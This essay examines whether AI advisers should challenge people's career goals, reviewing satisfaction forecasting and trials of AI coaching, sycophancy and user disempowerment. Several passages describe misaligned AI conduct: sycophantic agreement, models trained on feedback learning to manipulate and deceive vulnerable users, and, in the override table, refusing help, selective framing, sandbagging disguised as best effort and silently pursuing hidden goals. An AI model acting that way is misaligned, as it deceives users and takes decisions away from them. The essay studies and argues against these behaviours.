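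Paul argues that nobody can know what it is like to have a child before becoming a parent. She compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because only someone who has had it can know what it is like. Without that knowledge, a prospective parent can't judge the value of having a child. Paul concludes that people who decide by imagining what it would be like can't rationally choose to have a child or choose not to.

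On this view, other parents' reports would not help, just as a description of Vegemite does not tell someone what it tastes like. Paul doubts that even a perfect duplicate of the person could tell her enough. Paul does not think a cautious rule would help either, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because people would still need to know how good or bad the outcomes are.

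Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, replies that people can form reasonable expectations of an experience they have never had, because how it feels depends on other facts about it and on what they are like, and they can find out about both. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) also argues that people can decide rationally whether to have a child. It quotes Paul and Kieran Healy as saying that people who read about dissatisfied parents and tell themselves they will be different are only rationalising.

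Sharadin's reply is convincing for many experiences. Someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know what it is like, but she has excellent reason to avoid it. Paul would answer that a person needs to know how good or bad an experience is, not just whether it is good or bad. A reliable satisfaction forecast would supply some of this information. If the adviser predicts a rating of 7.2 with the post and 7.4 without it, the engineer can compare the numbers without knowing what either life feels like.

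The problem is harder if the experience also changes her core preferences, making it what Paul calls personally transformative. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that people can choose to become vampires, and that all of someone's friends and relatives have done so and love it. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but it reflects the preferences they have as vampires.

The table shows how this could affect the engineer if managing people changed what she cares about. She now values technical work, but as a director she would come to value influence.

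| | By her present standards | By her standards as a director |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a director | 6 | 8 |
| Life as an engineer | 7 | 5 |

She would rate her life 8 if she took the post and 7 if she didn't, judging in each case by the standards she would have at the time. An accurate adviser would predict that the post would raise her satisfaction by a point. By her present standards, though, it would make her life a point worse. A better forecast wouldn't determine which standards she should use, and it isn't obvious that she should use the later ones just because she will come to have them.

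The problem is probably smaller for a director's post than for a first child. The engineer has watched directors at work, may have led a team herself, and could return to engineering. An adviser could help her by predicting both her satisfaction rating and how her priorities might change, so that she could decide whether she wanted to become someone with those priorities.

### Do overestimates motivate people?

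Correcting people's forecasts might do harm if they need to be overoptimistic to work hard. Someone who expects a promotion to change her life will probably work harder on her application than someone who expects to gain 0.2 points of satisfaction.

In *How Affective Forecasts Reflect Social Goals, Inform Decisions, and Motivate Goal-Directed Action*, Carlson tested what makes forecasts motivating. Participants answered survey questions to qualify for a chance to earn either $5 or $100, and Carlson measured their effort by how long they spent on the questions. They also predicted how they would feel if denied the chance. Participants who considered the money more important made less accurate forecasts but believed their forecasts were more accurate.

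Participants whose forecasts were more vivid put more effort into the important prize than into the unimportant one. Neither the strength of the feeling they forecast nor the accuracy of the forecast predicted this difference. If the same is true of careers, an adviser could correct how much satisfaction the engineer expects without weakening her effort, as long as she can still picture the goal clearly. Applying the result to careers is a large step, because the experiment involved modest sums of money, measured effort as time spent on a survey, and asked participants to forecast disappointment.

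Carlson also followed medical students through their assignment to training programmes. Students who more accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the result got programmes they had ranked higher and were more satisfied with them. Accuracy did not appear to hold them back, but this is poor evidence that it helped, because students who get their first choice may find it easier to feel as they expected.

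Even if overestimates motivate people, they motivate them towards bad goals as well as good ones. Suppose the engineer won't complete a long application unless she expects the post to raise her satisfaction by at least 0.3 points. If it would actually raise it by 0.2, her forecast of 0.6 leads her to make a worthwhile application that she would otherwise have skipped. If it would lower her satisfaction by 0.2, the same forecast leads her to work hard for a post that would leave her less satisfied. The case for leaving her optimism alone is therefore strongest when the adviser's forecast also favours her goal. It gives the adviser no reason to withhold a forecast that counts against the goal.

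### When satisfaction is the person's own reason

The engineer says that the post will make her happy. If that is why she wants it, the argument can do without the claims that welfare is only satisfaction and that welfare should decide everything:

1. She wants the post because she expects to be more satisfied with it.
2. She would in fact be less satisfied with it.
3. So her reason for wanting it is mistaken.

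This argument uses her own standard, so the adviser doesn't have to take a view on what makes a life good. Its conclusion is also weaker, because she has lost one reason for wanting the post but may have others. "It will make me happy" sometimes just means "I want it", and the adviser can find out by asking whether she would still want the post if it made her no more satisfied.

If she says no, the forecast removes her main reason for applying. But she could be even less satisfied with another goal, so the adviser would also have to forecast her satisfaction in the senior technical role before she gave up the directorship for it. If she says yes because of her parent, other predictions matter more, such as whether the salary would cover the care and whether she would have time to visit. If she wants the post both for her parent and for her own satisfaction, she has to decide whether the help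 is worth a loss of 0.2 points, and she might easily decide that it is.

A forecast can also give her a reason to take up a goal she has rejected. In the earlier example, she might never apply because she overestimated how much rejection would hurt. If that fear is her only reason not to apply, an accurate forecast removes it. The expected effect of applying on her satisfaction is then too small to be much of a reason in itself, so she can decide based on how much she wants the job.

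## Helping a person revise a goal, and what trials of AI advice have found

A forecast can change the engineer's mind about the director's post only if it is relevant to her reasons for wanting it, and she may not yet be clear about those reasons. An adviser can ask what the goal is for, have her picture an ordinary day after reaching it, or tell her how other people fared. It can also suggest trying the work on a small scale, or look for other ways to get what she wants from the post. Researchers have tested some of these methods far more than others, and mostly to help people reach goals rather than reconsider them.

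### Asking what the goal is for

An adviser can ask the engineer what the post would give her that she doesn't have now, and then ask the same about each answer. She might say that it would give her a higher salary, that the salary would pay for a carer for her mother, and that the carer would let her mother stay in her own home. In that case the adviser should forecast care costs, because the engineer's own life satisfaction is secondary. If her last answer is instead "people would finally take me seriously", the home-buyer study gives the adviser some reason to doubt her hopeful forecast.

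Trials of AI coaches for goal setting have had modest results. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) randomly assigned 517 people to an AI career coach, a written questionnaire on much the same topics, or no support. Two weeks later, the people with the coach had made more progress on their goals than those with no support, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than those who filled in the questionnaire.

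The coach's main advantage over the questionnaire was that people felt more accountable. That helps someone who has chosen a good goal, but an engineer who feels accountable to a chatbot for sending an application may find it harder to drop the goal. The researchers also tested whether the coach worked by leading people to goals that better fitted their interests and values, and found no evidence that it did.

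*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial with 543 people in which guidance and feedback from a chatbot led to better goals and plans but didn't make people more committed or more likely to intend to act. The researchers rated goals on how specific they were, so "Apply for the director's post by 1 March" would score well even if the job would make the person miserable.

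A Stanford team built an exercise coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo, that asks people about their aims and past attempts before it proposes a plan. According to Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset*, an ordinary language model did this badly because it wandered off topic and gave unrequested advice. The team therefore split the job between two AI agents. One picks a conversational move from a list of 11, such as an open question or a simple reflection, and the other writes the reply.

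*Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week study with 54 people. People whose app included Beebo, a language model assistant, increased their physical activity by about as much as those whose app had no language model. The Beebo users also became more satisfied with how active they were and more convinced that physical activity did them good. But the paper did not test the survey answers for statistical significance, and the sample was too small to detect a modest difference in activity between the groups.

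The people without Beebo had answered the same reflective questions in writing. Neither the career coach nor Beebo clearly produced better results than a written version of its own questions, so the engineer might get much of the benefit by answering the questions on paper. A chatbot can, however, follow up on a vague answer.

### Picturing a day and trying the job

The adviser could ask her to describe, hour by hour, a Tuesday in her third year as a director, when the title will no longer be new. An hourly account makes her include the commute and the budget meetings. The evidence for this exercise is indirect and mixed. Thinking about the rest of life helped the football fans, but it did not help the people predicting patients' quality of life, who did better by thinking about adaptation. The adviser should therefore also ask what she would have got used to by then, and treat her new forecast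 as a second estimate rather than a correction.

She will probably get stuck at some point because she doesn't know how directors spend an ordinary afternoon. She can ask a director about the parts she doesn't know. Reports from people who have held the post, including those who stepped down, can also fill some of the gaps.

A small trial, such as covering for a director on leave or running one budget round, would give her first-hand experience. Suppose her phone prompts her to rate how she feels, on a scale from 0 to 6, ten times each working day for two weeks. That gives 100 ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, their average has a standard error of 1.2 ÷ √100, or 0.12. If she does the same for two weeks in her present job, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.17.

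That is precise enough to show that she feels half a point worse as a director, but not to reliably detect the advantage of a little under 0.2 points an hour that would make up for the longer hours. Ratings from the same day also tend to resemble each other, so the real precision would be lower.

A trial can mislead her in other ways too. The work is new, which may make it more exciting or more tiring than it would be later, and she won't have to dismiss anyone as a stand-in. She may also settle in more slowly than she would if the post were permanent. A two-week trial is better for finding out whether she can stand the meetings than for predicting how satisfied she will be in three years.

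### Finding another route

Once the engineer knows what she wants from the post, she can ask whether something else would provide it. If she needs money for her mother's care, a senior technical role or a different employer might pay enough. If she wants more say over what her team builds, she might get it without managing forty people. The adviser has to check that the alternative serves the same purpose, since a technical role that offers half the raise may not pay for a carer.

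An AI adviser also has to be careful about how it suggests alternatives. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, tested a program that used a planning algorithm, not a language model, to recommend which goal to pursue first. Users entered at least five goals, broke each into milestones, and estimated how long everything would take and how valuable it was compared with the most important thing they wanted to do in their lives. The program then recommended the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour of work.

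The 259 participants either got these recommendations, got a goal picked at random from their own list, or set goals without the program. People rated the algorithm's choices as less useful and less interesting than the goals others set for themselves, and worse than the random picks. Those given the algorithm's choice reported a median motivation of 6.3 out of 10 to pursue it and planned to spend a median of two hours on it in the following week. The medians for people who chose their own goals were 8 out of 10 and eight hours.

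Lieder and colleagues give two explanations. First, ranking goals by points per hour favoured small, quick ones. Suppose the engineer gives the director's post 100 points and expects it to take 1,000 hours of work. She gives tidying her online profile 2 points and expects it to take two hours. The post earns 0.1 points an hour and the profile earns 1, so the program would recommend starting with the profile. Second, users may have made this worse by underestimating how much more their big goals mattered, which the scale from 1% to 100% encouraged.

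The second explanation is that people are less motivated by goals they haven't chosen. The random picks support this, since they motivated people about as little as the algorithm's choices did (a median of 6). But part of the difference arose simply because people without the program rated the goal they considered most important, while the random picks came from anywhere on a list of five or more.

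Users' satisfaction ratings would not have exposed the problem. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the algorithm's suggestions 0.61 and the random ones 0.57. Lieder and colleagues propose letting people choose among several suggestions instead of giving them one. In the engineer's case, the adviser could list three other ways to pay for the care and ask which of them she would consider, or whether she can think of a fourth.

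### Telling her the forecast

Suppose the engineer writes that the post will make her happy and asks for help with the application. She has already given her own forecast, a gain of 0.6 points. The adviser could reply:

"I'll start on the application, but my forecast is less hopeful than yours. I expect that in three years you'd rate your life about 0.2 points lower out of 10 as a director than if you stayed where you are. That's a small difference. I'm 80% sure the effect is between 0.8 points lower and 0.4 points higher, so there's about a one in three chance that you'd be more satisfied as a director."

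She asks what it doesn't know. "I don't know who you'd report to, how much of the work is budgets, or whether the hours are negotiable. Any of those could change the forecast. I also can't tell you how to weigh a carer for your mother against 0.2 points. Would you still want the post if it made you no happier?"

She says she would, because of her mother. The AI adviser replies, "Then the forecast may not be a strong reason to stop. Shall we work out whether the salary would cover a carer, and whether the technical role's salary would too?"

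The adviser gives the size of the effect, a range and the odds, because "you'd be less satisfied" on its own would sound much more certain than it is. It names facts she could ask the firm about. It leaves her to weigh these herself, and it doesn't hold back the application until she answers.

An adviser may use those numbers only if its ranges have held up in tests like the ones described earlier. Otherwise, it should leave them out and say something like, "People who buy a home for the status often expect too much from it. Nobody has tested whether that's true of promotions, and I can't predict it for you."

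### What people did with AI advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest trial of what happens after people get personal advice from a chatbot. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose one topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it, and then discussed it for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024.

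The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. Eight conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether the instructions to the model stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete or general advice, and whether the model saw the person's details and answers. In the ninth, people talked about a hobby or interest instead. A second model screened the replies, and the system replaced any it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

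About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. The share was 77.7% when the model had seen people's details and 73.6% when it hadn't. The other two settings made no clear difference. In a separate breakdown by topic, people followed career advice less often (64.8%) than health advice (73.0%).

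People didn't seem to become more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice, and the share was also above 60% for the most consequential advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said yes to please the researchers. Still, if people are about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, an AI adviser can't count on them to discount an unreliable forecast.

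The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and life satisfaction, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, and both groups were roughly back at their original level. The advice therefore had no detectable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies, and any it did have was probably very small.

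People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. But the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies, so those who follow advice may simply be more ready to change something. Symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened for about 6–8% of people, whichever conversation they had.

If a company rewarded its model for how people feel at the end of a chat, the model would learn to avoid discussing their problems, because people feel worse immediately after discussing them.

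The trial provides little evidence about advisers that help people revise large goals. It covered one conversation with a model that is now several generations old, and two or three weeks is too short a time to tell whether a career change has worked out. The researchers didn't ask people to forecast their satisfaction or record whether they had given up a major goal. The trial also had no group that talked to a human adviser, and no group that talked to nobody.

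Using a chatbot for longer may make people more receptive to its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Over that time, people became more willing to take its advice, felt closer to it and rated it as more competent. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. But everyone used a chatbot, so some of the change could come from taking part in a study.

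Personal details had a different effect here than in the British trial. After the first session, people whose chatbot was instructed to personalise its replies were less willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it can feel intrusive when a stranger already seems to know you. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. If an adviser opens with "given how you feel about your evenings", the engineer might ignore a forecast she would have listened to a week later.

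AI conversations can have lasting benefits when they are part of a purpose-built program. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave a random half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women free access to an app that combines a chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. Over six months, their mental health improved by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the women who waited for access. Fewer than 10% still used the app by the end, but the group had kept up habits it taught, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines.

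That result doesn't contradict the British one. The women were distressed at the start, they practised for weeks instead of 20 minutes, and the comparison group got no chatbot. The app also taught them to cope better with their existing lives, which is different from helping someone decide whether to become a director.

### Advice that agrees too easily

An adviser can't help the engineer reconsider a goal if it approves of whatever she proposes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 language models with human replies to the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the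 writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

In one of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. Those with the agreeable chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies higher. In the other experiments, neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed these effects.

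An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The engineer's plans affect her mother and perhaps a partner, and an adviser that tends to agree with her might never mention either person.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, varies by model and by topic. Anthropic found it in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't. A newer model, trained on made-up relationship conversations, had half its predecessor's rate for relationships in a test on difficult cases, though other changes to the model may have contributed. These figures come from the company's own automated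 grader.

Agreeable advice can still be better than none. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people worked through tasks such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive these people apart.

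A version of the chatbot told to flatter more brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from the arguments and allow for the flattery. In line with this, the chatbot moved regular AI users further from their initial leaning than it moved occasional users.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared agreeable chatbots with franker ones and had no group without a chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. An agreeable adviser could leave the engineer better informed than she would be alone but worse off than she would be with a frank one. She is also more attached to her goal than people are to a share-price forecast, so she might be slower to notice an argument against her goal.

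### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users decide how much an adviser challenges them. Today's assistants mostly behave like a concierge, carrying out requests even when something else would serve the user better. Under the proposal, users would choose among three roles, each explained in plain language. The last column of the table applies these roles to the engineer.

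| Role | What the user wants | With the director's post |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | "Do it" | Writes the application and rehearses the interview |
| Collaborator | "Think with me" | Compares the post with the technical role and helps her find what she wants from each |
| Coach | "Challenge me" | Points out that she wants the post in order to be happy and that the forecast goes against it |

When the adviser disagrees with the person, it should give a brief reason based on her stated goals or on evidence. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch the adviser's role at any time. Anderson's group also wants an adviser to raise its objections in steps, starting with a light prompt and challenging her openly only if more is at stake. Companies would have to disclose what each role is trained to achieve.

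The group responds to the charge of paternalism by saying that the user has chosen to be challenged. It concedes that this answer is incomplete, because the default setting and the names of the roles also steer people. "Coach", for example, sounds more admirable than "concierge". The group wants companies to have both the default and the names audited.

People may choose an AI adviser that flatters them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

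In the same team's three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. The most popular style therefore had a small drawback that users could hardly have foreseen when they chose it. They might choose differently if the styles were clearly labelled, since few people would knowingly ask a sycophantic chatbot to help them decide about a job.

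Choosing a role doesn't settle whether a person wants to hear an unwelcome forecast. The engineer may pick the concierge just because she wants her CV done by Friday. The adviser could ask her once, at the start, whether she wants to be told if the evidence is against her goal, and then follow her answer.

Anderson's group argues that new settings won't be enough if companies keep training the underlying model for approval, because it will tend to go back to agreeing with users. This can be tested when the engineer has chosen the coach and says its forecast is wrong. If she adds that the present director goes home at five, the coach should revise the forecast, because it had assumed longer hours. If she only repeats that she would love the job, she has given it no new information about the job, so it should keep its forecast and still help her with the application.

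## What goes wrong when an adviser overrides a stated preference

When the engineer disagrees with the coach's prediction that she would be less satisfied as a director, the coach keeps its prediction but still helps her apply. A developer who trusted the prediction more could build an adviser that does less of what she asks. The table lists seven ways to act on the prediction, ordered by how much control they take from her.

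| What the adviser does | With the director's post | What it takes from her |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the forecast | Says it expects 0.2 points less satisfaction, then writes the letter | A minute of her time |
| Argues | Explains why the hours may outweigh the pay, and answers her objections | More time, and perhaps some confidence |
| Sets a default | Lists technical roles first in her job search unless she changes the order | Choices she makes without noticing |
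| Refuses | Says it won't write the letter because the post would be bad for her | Its help |
| Frames selectively | Describes only directors who regret taking the job | A fair picture of the post |
| Gives weaker help | Writes a limp letter and passes it off as its best | Good help, and any reason to look for it elsewhere |
| Silently pursues another goal | Hides the vacancy while she thinks it is searching for her | The decision itself |

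Refusing to write the letter gives her less help than writing a weak one. Refusing comes earlier in the table because she knows she has been refused, so she can write the letter herself or ask another chatbot.

When the adviser discloses, argues or sets a default, the decision stays with her, so any change she makes to her goal is a revision. The refusal and everything below it in the table count as overriding, including selective framing, even though she still makes the final choice there.

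An adviser can also override a job seeker's preference through arguments and defaults. An argument becomes pressure if the adviser repeats it every time she opens the app. A job search has to list some roles first, but she should be able to see why technical roles come first and change the order in seconds.

### Blocking good goals to prevent bad ones

Suppose 1,000 people ask an adviser for help with a large goal, and 300 of them would end up less satisfied than if they had dropped it. The adviser flags 60% of those 300 and wrongly flags 30% of the other 700.

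| | Would be disappointed | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 210 | 390 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The adviser is twice as likely to flag a bad goal as a good one. Most of its flags are still wrong, because good goals outnumber bad ones by more than two to one. If it overrides all 390 flagged people, it blocks 210 good goals to prevent 180 disappointments.

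Suppose each of the 180 disappointed people would lose 0.4 points of satisfaction and each of the other 210 would gain 0.4. Overriding everyone's preference would then prevent 72 points of loss but also 84 points of gain. It would raise total satisfaction only if the average disappointment did more than 1.17 times (210 ÷ 180) as much harm as the average success did good.

The flags are still worth disclosing. A flagged person has a 46% chance of disappointment, compared with 20% for someone without a flag, and she can combine that with things the adviser doesn't know. For example, she may have done the job for six months while her boss was ill, or she may have taken up the goal to please her father. If half of the correctly flagged people drop their goals but only a fifth of the wrongly flagged do, disclosure prevents 90 disappointments and loses 42 good goals, a net gain of about 19 points.

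Disclosure loses this advantage if people just follow the advice. In the British trial of AI advice, about three quarters of people said they had followed it. If three quarters of both flagged groups dropped their goals, they would avoid 135 disappointments but give up about 158 good goals. This is another reason to give people the odds rather than tell them whether to drop a goal.

Some people also have good reasons to accept disappointment. If 60 of the 180 want their goal mainly for someone else's sake, as the engineer may want the salary to pay for her mother's care, overriding stops 270 people who had reason to go on and 120 who didn't.

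A stricter adviser could flag only its clearest cases, say 20% of the 300 people who would be disappointed and 3% of the 700 who would not. It would be right about 60 people and wrong about 21, so overriding their preferences would do more good than harm on average. But the other 240 would be disappointed without a warning, and no adviser has yet shown that it can predict satisfaction with large life decisions this accurately.

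### Errors that nobody can see

An override also prevents the adviser from collecting the evidence that would expose its mistakes. If the adviser keeps all 390 people from their goals, none of them finds out what reaching the goal would have been like, and the company can't tell the 210 from the 180. If the adviser discloses its prediction instead, some flagged people go ahead anyway, and their later ratings help show how often the flags are wrong.

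A company can exploit a forecast that its user cannot check. Suppose the engineer's current employer provides the adviser and would have to pay a recruiter if she left. The adviser tells her she would be less satisfied at another firm, which sounds like concern for her welfare but also saves the employer money if she stays. If the unbiased forecast has a range of 0.6 points either way, the employer could shift it by 0.2 points without her noticing. An outside auditor could detect the shift by submitting the same profiles to several versions of the adviser that differ only in who pays for them.

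Honest errors are a problem too if millions of people use the same model. Friends and careers advisers also misjudge jobs, but they make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out across the population. If *e* is the typical error of one forecast, *n* the number of people and ρ the correlation between their forecasts' errors, then:

typical error of the average forecast = *e* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

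Suppose *e* is 0.5 points and a million people ask for advice. If their advisers' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average forecast is off by about 0.0005 points. If they all use one model and ρ is 0.3, it is typically off by 0.27 points, however many people ask. Friends' errors can also be correlated, since whole regions can share a belief such as the one about happy Californians. But a single model that underrated directors' satisfaction could discourage good candidates across an entire industry. Its errors would also hurt some groups more than others, because models predict satisfaction less accurately in some countries.

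Overriding also pushes people towards typical lives, because an adviser has the most data on common choices. Suppose the engineer wants to restore church organs instead, and the adviser has ratings from only 12 organ restorers, who average 8.2. Twelve ratings are too few to trust, so a careful forecaster moves the estimate towards the average for all jobs, say 7.2:

forecast = *w* × organ restorers' average + (1 − *w*) × average for all jobs

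With a weight *w* of 0.2, the forecast is 7.4. If thousands of engineers average 7.5, the adviser favours staying in engineering, although the restorers in its data are happier. This is statistically sound for a single forecast, but if the adviser uses it to steer everyone away from restoring organs, it will never have more than twelve ratings from restorers, and the forecast will never improve. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need different "experiments of living" to find out which ways of life are good.

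### Making people easier to satisfy

An adviser could also make its forecasts come true by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually represent a person's preferences with a single fixed reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much she wants them. Carroll and colleagues let the function change over time and let the AI influence it, so the developer has to choose which version of her preferences the AI should satisfy.

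Suppose a company scores the adviser on whether the engineer has what she wants a year from now. She has a 30% chance of getting the director's post and a 95% chance of keeping her present job. If the adviser talks her into wanting only her present job, its expected score rises from 0.30 to 0.95 because she is more likely to get what she wants, but nothing else in her life has improved.

Scoring the adviser on what she wanted at the start creates the opposite problem. Suppose she learns after a month that directors at her firm spend most of their time on redundancies, which would put her off the post. The adviser now scores better if it keeps her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of incentive "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding whether the earlier or the later self's preferences count, and find that each either permits undue influence or makes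 the AI too cautious.

In a later paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models recognised and targeted them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of an adviser's conversations could therefore miss most of the manipulation.

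### When people hand over the decision

People can lose control of a decision even if the adviser never opposes them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Anthropic illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to quit a job. The table's last column gives the share of all conversations with severe potential for each kind of distortion.

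| What Claude may distort | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user gets a false idea of which other jobs would suit them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user starts to put titles or pay above the creative work they care about | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user sends a cover letter that stresses doubtful qualifications and omits their real motives | 1 in 6,000 |

A well-meaning adviser could distort the engineer's values in the other direction, by persuading her to care more about free evenings and less about influence than she really does. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering people whenever it replaces their value judgements with its own, even when its intentions are good.

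About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Anthropic puts the figure for education and careers below 1%, though that category presumably includes a lot of homework and CV editing. These figures are based on Claude's own ratings of risk. The researchers found evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048% of the conversations, and had taken a regretted or misaligned action in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because few people go back to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

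The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" counts as close even if a person chose "severe". The researchers also examined each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next.

Claude seldom forced anything on these users. They asked what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. This makes overriding their preferences more dangerous, because they would put up little resistance. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily, and next most often by false precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody can know. A satisfaction forecast with a decimal point could easily become another example of false precision.

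User ratings would reveal only some of these problems. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Conversations were rated below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated theirs favorably.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to take over from the user. Claude wrote 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest produced disempowering answers about as often as picking at random. Training with that preference model therefore wouldn't reliably teach an adviser to return decisions to the user.

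Relying on an adviser can also deprive people of practice in choosing. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of control. Someone with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without harm, but forgetting how to judge what matters in one's own life is different. The engineer learns to do this by predicting how a choice will turn out, making it and comparing the result with her prediction. If the adviser decides for her, she has nothing to compare and will be no better prepared for her next decision. Some of the heaviest users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Since the study covered single conversations, it can't show whether these people had lost the ability to decide or had always found it hard.

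### The case for stepping in

An adviser may have good reason to disobey a person if she asked it to in advance. To avoid resigning after one bad meeting, the engineer could ask her adviser, while she is calm, to hold any resignation letter for seven days. If she later tells it to send one at once and it waits, it disobeys her latest instruction to carry out her own earlier decision rather than the adviser's view of what is good for her.

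Her earlier decision may be out of date, however. She might have learned on Wednesday that the firm is defrauding its customers. A delay is therefore safer than a ban, and she should agree in advance on when the limit expires and who can lift it, such as a friend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes similar safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The agent and the user agree on what the agent may do and when it must stop, and the agent may not exceed those limits even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

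Acute crises are the clearest case for putting safety before a person's stated wishes. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts or ongoing abuse, in about one in 300 of the conversations they studied. They argue that immediate safety should take priority over empowerment for these users. OpenAI instructs its models to respond to suicidal thoughts with sympathy and a crisis line. If someone asks how to starve herself without others noticing, the model declines and offers other help.

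Among the 1,000 users, overriding flagged goals failed because a disappointment did about as much harm as a success did good. In a crisis, a missed warning may lead to a death, while an unnecessary one usually causes only a moment's irritation, so an adviser can be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. False alarms do more harm if people stop confiding in the adviser. But this argument can't justify overriding the engineer, who is thinking clearly about a choice that she can reverse and that may leave her 0.2 points worse off.

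In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a broader case for what they call libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves" and leaves them free to choose otherwise. For example, a firm can automatically enrol its staff in a pension plan and let anyone leave. This helps the many people who intend to save but never fill in the form. An adviser that puts technical roles first could claim the same justification if the engineer has said that she wants her evenings free but keeps clicking on the highest-paid jobs.

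The economist Robert Sugden objects that people may have no consistent inner preference for a nudge to serve. In 2016, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that paternalists who use nudges treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes, and try to work out what that agent wants. Psychologists have not found such an agent. Someone who takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there may make no error either time. Even with perfect information and self-control, she might still want whichever she saw first.

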